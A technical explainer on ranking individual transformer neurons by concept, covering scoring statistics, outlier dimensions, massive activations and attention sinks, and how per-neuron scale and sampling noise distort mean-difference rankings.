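# Outlier dimensions and activation scale in the ranking of transformer neurons

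## How neurons are scored one at a time

Neuron ranking is a way of finding which parts of a language model respond to a given concept, such as the French language, the past tense or the names of athletes. A researcher runs text through the model, records the activation (the numerical output) of every neuron, scores each neuron by how much its activation differs when the concept is present, and keeps the highest-scoring neurons. The score is usually a simple statistic, such as the difference between two averages or a correlation. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, some neurons and some inputs have far larger activations than the rest. These differences in scale can raise or lower a neuron's score for reasons unrelated to the concept.

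### What counts as a neuron

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector of numbers for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model starts from) and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, while the feed-forward layers, or MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), work on each token separately.

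An MLP layer normalizes the residual vector $h$, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, applies a nonlinear function $\varphi$ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by another matrix to get the vector that it adds to the stream. The MLP neurons are the units in the middle of this, and their activations are

$$a = \varphi\big(W\,\mathrm{LN}(h) + b\big).$$

LN stands for layer normalization. For a vector with $d$ coordinates,

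$$\mathrm{LN}(h)_j = g_j\,\frac{h_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(h_i-\mu)^2}} + c_j ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of that token's own coordinates and the gain $g_j$ and offset $c_j$ are learned numbers. (Implementations add a tiny constant under the root so that nothing divides by zero.) RMSNorm, a common variant, drops the mean and the offset and divides by $\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}$. In both versions the divisor measures the size of one token's vector, so it is the same for every coordinate at that token and changes from token to token.

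The ranking literature uses "neuron" for two different things. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) ranked MLP neurons, measured after the nonlinearity, in seven models of the open Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked the 768 coordinates of the hidden state in M-BERT, a multilingual language model, which they also call neurons. Both groups used the difference between class means, but a top score doesn't support the same conclusion in the two cases.

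The nonlinearity acts on each MLP neuron separately, so a single neuron is a real unit of the computation. Mixing the neurons together before that step would produce a different network. Gurnee and colleagues call axes like these neurons a privileged basis, and for this reason they expect that individual MLP neurons might mean something. The residual stream has no such step. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating its axes, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, aside from small complications from layer normalization. On that argument, a ranking of residual-stream coordinates ranks arbitrary axes.

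*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that, in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream coordinates reached absolute values above 6, far out in the tails. If the axes were arbitrary, large features should spread over many coordinates and none should stand out like this. The paper also describes versions of the model trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These performed essentially as well, but the heavy tails disappeared from the stream. That left the Adam optimizer as the most likely cause, because it rescales each weight's update separately and so treats the axes in which the weights are stored as special. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this directly on identical models of 12 million parameters. Excess kurtosis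 (a measure of heavy tails, zero for a bell curve) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD, a simpler optimizer. The models are tiny, but the result is consistent with Adam being the cause. A residual-stream coordinate can therefore stand out because of how the weights were trained, regardless of what it encodes.

MLP neurons and residual-stream coordinates also have differently shaped distributions. In the Pythia models, an MLP neuron's activation is the output of GELU, which never goes below about −0.17, so its values cluster near zero with a tail on the positive side. Residual-stream coordinates take both signs freely. In the gated MLPs of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can also take either sign. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) splits these activations by sign before ranking them.

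### Why score neurons separately

Ranking starts from a labelled probing dataset, in which each token has an activation vector and a label for whether the concept is present. Gurnee and colleagues built more than 100 yes-or-no tasks, including ones on parts of speech, programming languages, compound words and people's occupations. The share of positive examples ranged from 0.11 to 0.50. When the concept applied to a whole text, such as the language it was written in, they averaged each neuron's activation over the text's tokens and treated the average as one data point.

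The choice of negative examples matters a good deal, and no scoring method can make up for a bad choice. For example, a researcher might be looking for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the negatives are random tokens, few of them refer to people, so a neuron that responds to any person will look like a politician neuron. A neuron that responds to politics in general will look like one if the negatives are instead the names of people who aren't politicians.

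The goal is usually a sparse probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from at most $k$ neurons. Finding the best $k$ is a hard combinatorial problem. One layer of Pythia 6.9B, the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, has 16,384 MLP neurons, and there are about $10^{19}$ ways to choose five of them. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case without its running time growing very quickly with the size of the problem. Optimal solvers exist for small $k$, but they take more computing time. The usual shortcut is to score each neuron separately, keep the $k$ with the highest scores, and train the classifier on those.

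Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) argued for scoring variables one at a time in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, before anyone applied the method to transformers. Their main examples were gene-expression data and text classification. The method only requires computing one score per variable and sorting the scores. It also resists overfitting, because it doesn't search through combinations of variables that might fit the sample by chance. If the variables don't covary within the classes, it can be optimal for a standard linear classifier.

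Neurons do covary, so scoring them separately can miss information they carry jointly. Guyon and Elisseeff illustrate this with four clumps of points at the corners of a square, where diagonally opposite corners belong to the same class. Each coordinate alone has the same distribution in both classes, so any score computed from one coordinate at a time rates both as uninformative, even though together they separate the classes perfectly. Every score below shares this weakness, and no rescaling of the activations fixes it.

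Researchers score neurons one at a time despite the tradeoffs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* ranks neurons by absolute mean difference on 113 yes-or-no tasks. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses the same score to choose features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of rarely active features. Ranking order matters most when $k$, the number selected, is small. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which looks for feed-forward neurons that predict factual hallucinations, compares top-ranked sets of 4 to 256 neurons with 250 random sets from the same layers. The advantage of the ranked sets shrinks as the sets grow, because a large enough random set recovers part of the same signal.

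### The scores

Let $p$ be the share of tokens in a dataset of $n$ tokens that have the concept. For one neuron, let $m_1$ be the average activation on tokens with the concept, $m_0$ the average on tokens without it, and $s$ the standard deviation over all $n$ tokens.

- The mean difference is $D = m_1 - m_0$. Rankings normally use its absolute value, so that a neuron that goes quiet at the concept counts as much as one that fires.
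- The correlation $r$ is the Pearson correlation between activation and label: their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations.
- The t-statistic is $D$ divided by its standard error, $w\sqrt{\frac{1}{pn}+\frac{1}{(1-p)n}}$, where $w$ is the neuron's standard deviation within the classes, pooled over both.
- The F-statistic is the variation between the class means divided by the variation within the classes, after each sum of squares has been divided by its degrees of freedom.
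- Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label.
- AUROC is the probability that a random token with the concept has a higher activation than a random token without it, with ties counting half.

Mutual information is harder to estimate than the other scores, but some papers use it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, selects features by the mutual information between their firing and the class label.

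### How D, r, t and F are related

Four of these scores are close relatives. Code the label $y$ as 1 for tokens with the concept and 0 for the rest. (Coding it as 1 and −1 gives the same $r$.) The neuron's overall mean is $p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$, and the average of activation times label is $p\,m_1$. The covariance is therefore

$$\mathrm{cov}(x,y) = p\,m_1 - p\,\big(p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0\big) = p(1-p)\,D .$$

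The label's own standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

$$r = \frac{p(1-p)\,D}{s\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{D\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{s} .$$

So the correlation is the mean difference divided by the neuron's standard deviation, times a factor that depends only on the labels. That factor is 0.5 when the classes are balanced and 0.31 when 11% of the tokens are positive. It doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every neuron in a dataset. But a correlation of 0.3 reflects a larger separation for a rare concept than for a balanced one.

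The F-statistic needs one more step. The total sum of squares of the activations around their mean is $n s^2$. The part that comes from the difference between the classes is

$$n p\,(1-p)^2 D^2 + n(1-p)\,p^2 D^2 = n\,p(1-p)\,D^2 ,$$

which is exactly $r^2$ times the total. The part within the classes is what remains, $(1-r^2)\,n s^2$. With two classes the between-class part has one degree of freedom and the within-class part has $n-2$, so

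$$F = \frac{(n-2)\,r^2}{1-r^2} .$$

Substituting the within-class part into the definition of $t$ gives $t^2 = F$. Because $n$ is the same for every neuron, $F$ increases as $r^2$ rises from 0 to 1. On one dataset with two classes, $F$, absolute $t$ and absolute $r$ therefore rank the neurons in the same order. A comparison of selection methods that includes the F-statistic, such as that of Gurnee and colleagues, thus also includes the correlation ranking. Agreement between $F$ and $|r|$ is not evidence, because it follows from the arithmetic.

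The identity requires absolute correlations and a t-statistic with a pooled variance. According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.feature_selection.f_regression*, F scores and signed correlations give the same order if all the correlations are positive. Welch's version of the t-statistic, which lets the two classes have different variances, is not a function of $r$ alone and can order neurons differently.

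The mean difference is not part of the family because its formula does not include $s$. Here are the values of two residual-stream coordinates on eight tokens, four with the concept and four without.

| | Coordinate A | Coordinate B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values with the concept | 40, 20, 0, −20 | 3, 2, 2, 1 |
| Values without the concept | 30, 10, −10, −30 | 1, 0, 0, −1 |
| Mean difference D | 10 | 2 |
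| Overall standard deviation s | 22.9 | 1.22 |
| Correlation r | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| t | 0.55 | 3.46 |
| F | 0.3 | 12 |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.97 |

A's mean difference is five times B's, but B ranks higher on every other score in the table and is clearly the better detector. A threshold of 0.5 classifies seven of B's eight tokens correctly, while A's values with and without the concept are thoroughly interleaved. A's class means differ by 10 only because its values are spread over a range of 70, and with that much spread, a gap of 10 between two groups of four can easily arise by chance.

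Statisticians already know this. Early in their checklist for practitioners, Guyon and Elisseeff ask whether the variables are commensurate, meaning on comparable scales. They note that researchers usually standardize gene-expression data because the abundance of messenger RNA varies by several orders of magnitude from gene to gene. Transformer activations also differ in scale, and they present other problems as well.

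Per-neuron scale, the typical spread of one neuron's values over tokens, determines the results in the table above because $D$ grows with it and $r$ does not. Extreme tokens, on which a neuron takes a value far outside its usual range, can also distort the correlation, because a few of them may account for most of $s$ and can shift a class mean. Per-token scale is the overall size of one token's activation vector, which all neurons at that token share. Layer normalization removes it at only some points in the network. If tokens with the concept tend to have larger or smaller vectors than the rest, many neurons can score highly for that reason alone.

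## Outlier dimensions, massive activations and heavy-tailed neurons

Researchers use the word "outlier" for several kinds of extreme value. An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is large, or varies a great deal, on most inputs. A massive activation is an enormous value at a fixed coordinate on one or a few tokens. A heavy-tailed neuron, typically in an MLP, stays near zero on most tokens and activates strongly on a few. The difference matters for ranking because an outlier dimension is extreme on most tokens, while a few tokens account for most of the spread in massive activations and heavy-tailed neurons. Rules for detecting one kind often detect another as well.

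### Coordinates that are large on most inputs

*BERT Busters* (2021) defines outlier dimensions by a model's weights, not its activations. Each layer of BERT ends in a layer normalization with a learned gain and offset for every coordinate. A coordinate qualifies in a layer if its gain and offset both lie at least three standard deviations from their means in that layer. It is an outlier dimension if it qualifies in at least half of the layers. Two of the 768 coordinates in BERT-base, 308 and 381, meet this definition.

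The thresholds are partly a matter of choice. The paper required only a third of the layers for BERT-large, and only two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT. The rule is also an indirect guide to activations. Coordinate 308 has high values in most layers, but 381 stands out only in layers 7 to 10, so a researcher who reads activations from layer 3 might see nothing unusual about it. The rule doesn't carry over to GPT-2, whose layers, like those of most later models, end in an MLP rather than a normalization step.

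Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, used activations instead. They ran 50,000 text fragments through eight models and ranked the magnitudes of all coordinates in a layer, over all fragments, in a single list. A coordinate is an outlier dimension if its median magnitude falls in the top 1% of that list. At least half of its values must then be in the top 1%, so at most 2% of coordinates can qualify. For Pythia-12b, which has 5,120 coordinates per layer, the maximum is 102, and the last layer has 36. The other seven models have between 4 and 38.

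The two rules classify some coordinates differently. Most of the last-layer outliers that Macocco and colleagues found are not outliers in earlier layers, so they would fail a rule that requires a coordinate to stand out in half of the layers. A coordinate that takes huge values on 40% of inputs fails the top-1% rule, even though it may have one of the largest standard deviations in the layer.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, prefer the term "rogue dimensions" for coordinates whose mean is far from zero and whose variance is disproportionately high. Their most striking example is coordinate 667 of XLNet, an early transformer. In the last layer, it averages 180.0, while the other 767 coordinates together average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

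A large mean and a large variance affect ranking differently. If a coordinate were exactly 180 on every token, its mean would be 180 in both classes and the difference would be zero. To check whether coordinate 667 behaved this way, Timkey and van Schijndel removed it and compared token pairs before and after using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. The new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that this coordinate drives the differences between token pairs as well as the high average similarity.

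### Single enormous values

In LLaMA2-7B, almost all entries of the residual stream are below 1 in magnitude, but a few are in the thousands. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) called these massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. By their definition, which they describe as loose, a massive activation has a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude of the hidden state. In the hidden state they report for LLaMA2-7B, the median is 0.2 and the five largest magnitudes are 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157. The first four meet both conditions, but the fifth is only about 785 times the median.

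Massive activations are nearly constant across inputs. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 across 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of 141. They also occur at the same coordinates regardless of input, 1415 and 2533 in this model. Sun and colleagues compared these coordinates with outlier features as defined earlier by Dettmers and colleagues (2022), which must have magnitudes above 6 at more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens. None of the 10 coordinates that met this definition in LLaMA2-7B, or the 25 in LLaMA2-13B, had massive activations, so the two phenomena are distinct, at least in these two models.

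The fixed thresholds work poorly at both ends of the model size range. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, note that small models show the same pattern at values below 100. They instead take the largest coordinate at the affected token and measure how far the leading coordinates stand apart from the rest. This measure, called isolation, is the largest ratio between neighbours when the magnitudes are sorted. In Pythia-410m, it rises from near 1 to about 17 by the end of training. When isolation is near 1, the "massive" coordinate is only the top of a continuum, so any cutoff there is arbitrary.

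A larger model can fail the test for a different reason. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, applied the same thresholds to 24 recent models but compared each value with the median of its own token's vector. By this test, Qwen2.5-1.5B has no massive activations. Its largest value is 7,968, but the whole vector at that token is large, with a median of 13.9, so the ratio is only about 574. Nine tenths of the values in that layer are below 1.37, so the same peak is more than 5,800 times the layer's median and passes easily. The result therefore depends on which median the researcher uses. Comparing with the token's own median detects a coordinate that dominates its vector, while comparing with the layer's median can also flag a token whose vector is large throughout, which is a matter of per-token scale.

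### Neurons that fire rarely

Heavy-tailed neurons have no standard threshold of the kind that exists for massive activations. The natural measure is the kurtosis of one neuron's values over tokens: the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve gives 3. For a neuron that has the value $v$ on a share $q$ of tokens and zero on the rest,

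$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{q(1-q)} - 3 ,$$

which is 98 when the neuron fires on 1% of tokens and 998 when it fires on 0.1%. The value $v$ cancels, so the kurtosis measures how rarely the neuron fires and is silent on how hard. The firing tokens contribute a share $1-q$ of the variance. When $q$ is 1%, that is 99% of the variance from 1% of the tokens. For a bell curve, the most extreme 1% of tokens contribute about 8%.

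Papers on outliers often report kurtosis too, but of something else. Elhage and colleagues computed it across the coordinates of a single token's vector. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, first take each coordinate's root mean square over tokens, $R_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_t x_{t,j}^2}$, and then compute

$$\mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} R_j^4}{\Big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} R_j^2\Big)^2} .$$

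This equals 1 if all $d$ coordinates are the same size, and approaches $d$ if one of them dominates. The figures for XLNet's last layer give about 747, out of a possible 768. A high value means that a layer's coordinates are very unequal, but it does not measure whether any one neuron has heavy tails over tokens.

Coordinates of the same size by this measure can also behave very differently. Suppose an ordinary coordinate is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3, so its median magnitude is 0.2. The four unusual coordinates below each have a root mean square of 20 over 4,096 tokens.

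| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values | Always close to 20 | Bell curve around zero | Ordinary, but 1,280 on the first token | Ordinary, but 200 on 1% of tokens |
| Standard deviation | 0.3 | 20 | 20 | 19.9 |
| Median magnitude | 20 | 13.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Kurtosis over tokens | 3 | 3 | 4,090 | 98 |
| Top-1% rule for outlier dimensions | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Thresholds for massive activations | Fails | Fails | Passes | On the line |

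He and colleagues' measure has the same value whichever of the four a layer contains. Their alternative divides the largest coordinate at each token by the median coordinate, then averages over tokens. It would give a much smaller value for C, because the ratio is extreme on only one token. The correlation score uses the standard deviation, which separates A from the rest but is nearly identical for B, C and D.

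Coordinate D is hard to classify. Its value of 200 is exactly 1,000 times the median, so it just qualifies as a massive activation, but it fires on about 41 tokens, which could be athletes' names or anything else. Magnitude alone isn't enough to classify it. A researcher also has to check whether the extreme value is roughly constant and appears on the same few tokens regardless of the text, as in LLaMA2-7B, or changes with the content.

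### The largest values in current models

Chen and colleagues ran 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, through their 24 models, and 20 met their criterion for massive activations. The table lists six models with different designs. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. A hybrid model replaces most of its attention layers with linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones.

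| Model | Design | Largest value in the reported layer | Median at the same token | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | Dense | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Mixture of experts | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,240 |
| Qwen3 32B | Dense | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,850 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,620 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Hybrid | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |
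| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Hybrid, mixture of experts | 132 | 0.719 | 184 |

The maximum activation varies enormously between models of broadly similar size. Within a family, larger models usually have larger peaks, but family affects the peak far more than size does. When Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement on random subsets of 1,000 texts for four of the models, the maxima varied by at most about 10%, so a few odd texts do not explain the peaks. The largest value was in the residual stream in 22 of the 24 models. Chen and colleagues also recorded the gate inputs of the MLP neurons, but no model had its maximum there.

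The two mixture-of-experts models from the Qwen families have peaks 23 and 14 times lower than those of dense models of about the same size. Two pairs are weak evidence that the design lowers peaks, and the paired models may also differ in their training. gpt-oss-20b is also a mixture of experts and its peak is at least 43,008, so the design doesn't guarantee small peaks.

Output gates may explain the low values in Qwen3.5. An output gate is a learned multiplier that can shrink what a full attention layer adds to the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small hybrid models with and without this gate and found that it sharply reduced massive activations but did not eliminate them. Qwen3.5 has gates of this kind on its full attention layers, but nobody has retrained it without them to check whether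 they cause its low peaks.

Hybrids also differ from ordinary transformers in which layers have massive activations. In an ordinary transformer such as LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Su and colleagues found that in hybrids, massive activations spike just before each full attention layer and fade in between. In their 1.3-billion-parameter models with one type of linear attention, activations between spikes averaged 18% of the peak when one layer in twelve had full attention, and 78% when one in three did. They found the same pattern in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear families. A ranking of residual-stream coordinates in a hybrid may therefore change considerably from one layer to the next.

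### Which tokens have extreme values

Massive activations usually occur on the first token of the text. Sun and colleagues found them only there in LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2. LLaMA2-7B also has them on the first full stop or line break. A larger group of models, including LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2, also has them on other delimiters, such as commas, and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "from" and "of". In Mixtral-8x7B, these tokens lie mostly in the early part of a 4,096-token input. However, McClendon and colleagues found that the position can change when the same model is retrained from a different random seed.

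Outlier dimensions are also linked to position and punctuation, though less exclusively. Timkey and van Schijndel report that their rogue dimensions correlate strongly with both. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) reports that a single coordinate in BERT-base holds the smallest value in 96.6% of all token vectors. The same coordinate is already extreme in the position vector that BERT adds to the first token's embedding. When RoBERTa was trained from scratch with and without position vectors, the outliers appeared only in the version that had them.

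The outliers in that experiment may have failed to form because the model had learned so little. Without positional vectors, RoBERTa can't use word order at all, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 354, compared with 4.3 for the normal version. Positional vectors can't be the general cause in any case, because Pythia, Mistral and Llama encode position inside the attention layers instead of adding positional vectors to the stream, and Macocco and colleagues found outlier dimensions in all three.

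Outlier dimensions are also related to token frequency. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) found that in BERT and RoBERTa, the magnitude at these dimensions correlates with how often the current token occurred in the training data. Macocco and colleagues studied the last layer of newer models and found that outlier dimensions correlate, some positively and some negatively, with the frequency of the token the model predicts next. These correlations were much larger than those of most dimensions, which were close to zero.

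These correlations can distort neuron rankings. The positive examples in a probing dataset may come earlier in their texts than the negatives, be more common words, or precede commas more often. An outlier dimension can then differ between the classes even if it is unrelated to the concept, and because its scale is so large, even a weak association produces a large difference in means. Matching the classes on position and frequency before scoring would remove much of this problem.

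### Why some coordinates stand out

Rotating the axes of the residual stream would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so in theory no coordinate should be special. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature would contribute about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 1/36, of its size to a typical coordinate.

The Adam optimizer breaks this symmetry. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 0.1), SGD moves the weights in proportion to it, whichever axes they are stored in. Adam divides each component by a running estimate of that component's size, so on its first step both components become 1 and the step is along (1, 1). If the same two weights are stored in axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient's components are 2.19 and 2.05, and Adam again turns both into 1. In the original axes, that step is along (1.41, 0). The choice of axes therefore changes the direction in which Adam moves the weights, which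 affects what the model learns.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam caused the outliers after ruling out other explanations, and the later comparison with SGD supported this. They ruled out the parts of layer normalization that treat coordinates separately, the learned gains and the mean subtraction, by training a model without them. That model used RMSNorm with a single gain for all coordinates, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails. They also found that strong outliers form only when the layers share a set of axes. When every read from and write to the residual stream used a different random rotation, the heavy tails almost vanished from both the stream and the layers' inputs.

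Normalization still has a role. He and colleagues found outliers with every variant they tried, including one with no learned gains. But when they removed normalization and stabilized training by other means, their kurtosis measure peaked at around 20, sometimes thousands of times lower than in the standard design, and a model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted text equally well. This doesn't conflict with the results of Elhage and colleagues, who ruled out the coordinate-by-coordinate parts of normalization, because He and colleagues also removed the division by the vector's size. McClendon and colleagues suggest that this division would matter because each layer normalizes the stream before reading it, so the layer's output depends mostly on the vector's direction and a coordinate can grow very large without doing much harm. Adam's separate treatment of each weight would explain why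 the growth lines up with individual coordinates.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations to one layer in each model they examined. In Qwen3-4B, their main case, the first token's vector is unremarkable until layer 7. There, the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block amplifies the first token much more than the others, because its values are concentrated on coordinates with large gains. The feed-forward weights then amplify it further, making it hundreds of times larger than before. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the large values persist.

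Attention sinks appear in the next layer. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of the attention from other tokens even though it contains little information. The weights that a token assigns to itself and the tokens before it must sum to one, so an attention layer has to place the full weight somewhere even when none of those tokens is useful. Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations give this weight a place to go by acting as a constant bias. When they gave the attention layers an explicit learned bias, massive activations did not develop. They suggest that models use the first token because every later token can attend to it, and delimiters because little meaning is lost by using them this way.

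Training also affects how large the values become. Many tokens attend to a sink, so gradients from all of them accumulate there, and normalization shrinks those gradients in proportion to the size of the token's vector. On this account, a large vector limits how much the gradients change the sink token during training. McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero, makes the values smaller. In their experiments, peak magnitude scaled roughly with the inverse square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient roughly halved the peak.

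Which coordinates are affected depends on the random seed. Three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their seed shared none of their three largest coordinates at the sink: 357, 130 and 966 in the first run, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first run, the final top three were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. A coordinate's number therefore has no meaning outside one trained model, so a finding that coordinate 357 ranks first can't be tested by looking up coordinate 357 in another run.

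If training choices cause the outliers, other choices should prevent them. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that doesn't favour the stored axes. They also used an RMSNorm with one gain for all coordinates and added a learned projection that spreads out large values from the embeddings. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens with these changes, which added 2% to the training time. Its excess kurtosis was close to zero, compared with 1,819 for a standard model.

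The aim was to store activations in four bits, which is difficult when a few values are very large. Such a model would also be a useful control for neuron ranking. If all residual-stream coordinates had about the same spread, the mean-difference and correlation scores would rank them in nearly the same order.

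## How a neuron's scale drives its mean-difference score

In most models, some coordinates vary far more than others, and the mean-difference score grows in direct proportion to that variation. Suppose a neuron's activation $x$ becomes $cx + b$ on every token. Its new mean difference is

$$D' = (c\,m_1 + b) - (c\,m_0 + b) = c\,D .$$

Multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 multiplies its score by 10, although the new values contain the same information about the concept. Adding a constant $b$ to every activation doesn't change the score, because $b$ cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. An outlier dimension therefore distorts the ranking only if its activations vary a lot, as those of coordinate 667 of XLNet do.

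### Weak differences in high-variance coordinates

Consider a residual-stream coordinate whose standard deviation within each class is 40 and whose true class means differ by 4. Compare it with an ordinary neuron that has a within-class standard deviation of 0.5 and a difference of 1. If the values in each class follow a bell curve with standard deviation $w$, then the gap between a random token with the concept and a random token without it has mean $D$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,w$. This gives

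$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2}\,w}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

| | High-variance coordinate | Ordinary neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation within each class | 40 | 0.5 |
| True mean difference | 4 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy of the best threshold, balanced classes | 52% | 84% |
| Correlation with the label, balanced classes | 0.05 | 0.71 |

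The high-variance coordinate is barely better than chance at detecting the concept, but its mean difference is four times the ordinary neuron's. Collecting more data makes it more likely that the coordinate is wrongly ranked higher. With 100 tokens per class, sampling noise sometimes brings its measured difference close to zero, and it outranks the ordinary neuron about 89% of the time. With 3,200 tokens per class, it does so 99.9% of the time, because the estimates have settled near 4 and 1.

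A true difference of 4 may also have little to do with the concept. It is only a tenth of this coordinate's standard deviation, so a slight imbalance between the classes in position or word frequency could produce it.

### Sampling noise

A high-variance coordinate can reach the top of the ranking even when its true difference is zero, because the means of two finite samples differ by chance. If the coordinate has standard deviation $w$, with $n_1$ tokens in one class and $n_0$ in the other, the standard error of the difference is $w\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_0}$. With $w = 40$ and 100 tokens per class, the standard error is 5.66. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is about 0.80 times its standard deviation, so this coordinate's absolute mean difference averages about 4.5.

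The ordinary neuron in the table above has a standard error of only 0.07 at the same sample size, so its measured difference stays close to 1. The next table shows how often a coordinate with no true difference would outrank it.

| Independent tokens per class | Standard error | Average absolute difference | Chance of exceeding 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5.66 | 4.5 | 86% |
| 800 | 2 | 1.6 | 62% |
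| 3,200 | 1 | 0.8 | 32% |
| 12,800 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

A layer can have many such coordinates. The last layer of Pythia-12b has 36 outlier dimensions. If they all had a standard deviation of 40 and no connection to the concept, about 31 of them would outrank the ordinary neuron at 100 tokens per class, and about 11 would still outrank it at 3,200.

Probing datasets are often small enough for this to matter. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways of ranking neurons and dropped any concept with fewer than 200 examples. At 200 tokens per class, the mean difference for a coordinate with a standard deviation of 40 has a standard error of 4. The error is larger for rare concepts, because the smaller class contributes most of it. With 1,000 tokens split evenly, the standard error is 2.5, but it rises to 4.0 if only 11% of the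 tokens are positive, as in the least balanced of Gurnee and colleagues' tasks.

Attributes with more than two values can make the noise worse. For these attributes, Probeless, Antverg and Belinkov's version of the raw score, adds up the absolute differences in mean activation between all pairs of values. Four grammatical cases, for instance, give six pairs. With 100 tokens per case, an irrelevant coordinate with a standard deviation of 40 would score about 27 on average. An ordinary neuron whose mean differs by 1 for one case and is the same for the other three would score about 3.

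Ranking the neurons separately on two halves of the data helps distinguish noise from a weak but real difference. A neuron that ranks highly by chance in one half will usually have a very different score in the other, often with the opposite sign. A real difference of 4 will appear in both halves if they are large enough. The halves must not share texts, because the same chance difference could then appear in both.

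### Tokens from the same text

The standard error above wrongly assumes that tokens from the same text are independent. They share a topic, a language and an author. Many words repeat, entering the model with the same embedding each time, and attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. A neuron whose activation is unusually high at one token is therefore likely to have high activations at others in the same text, whether or not the concept is involved.

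Suppose the $n$ tokens of a class come from texts of $T$ tokens each, all with the same label, and a neuron's values at any two tokens in one text have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the class mean is then

$$\frac{w^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (T-1)\,\rho\big)$$

instead of $w^2/n$. If 3,200 tokens come from 32 texts of 100 tokens and $\rho$ is only 0.1, the factor in brackets is 10.9. The 3,200 tokens are worth about 294 independent ones, and the standard error for the high-variance coordinate is 3.3 instead of 1. Longer texts barely help, since even infinitely long ones would be worth only $32/0.1 = 320$ independent tokens per class.

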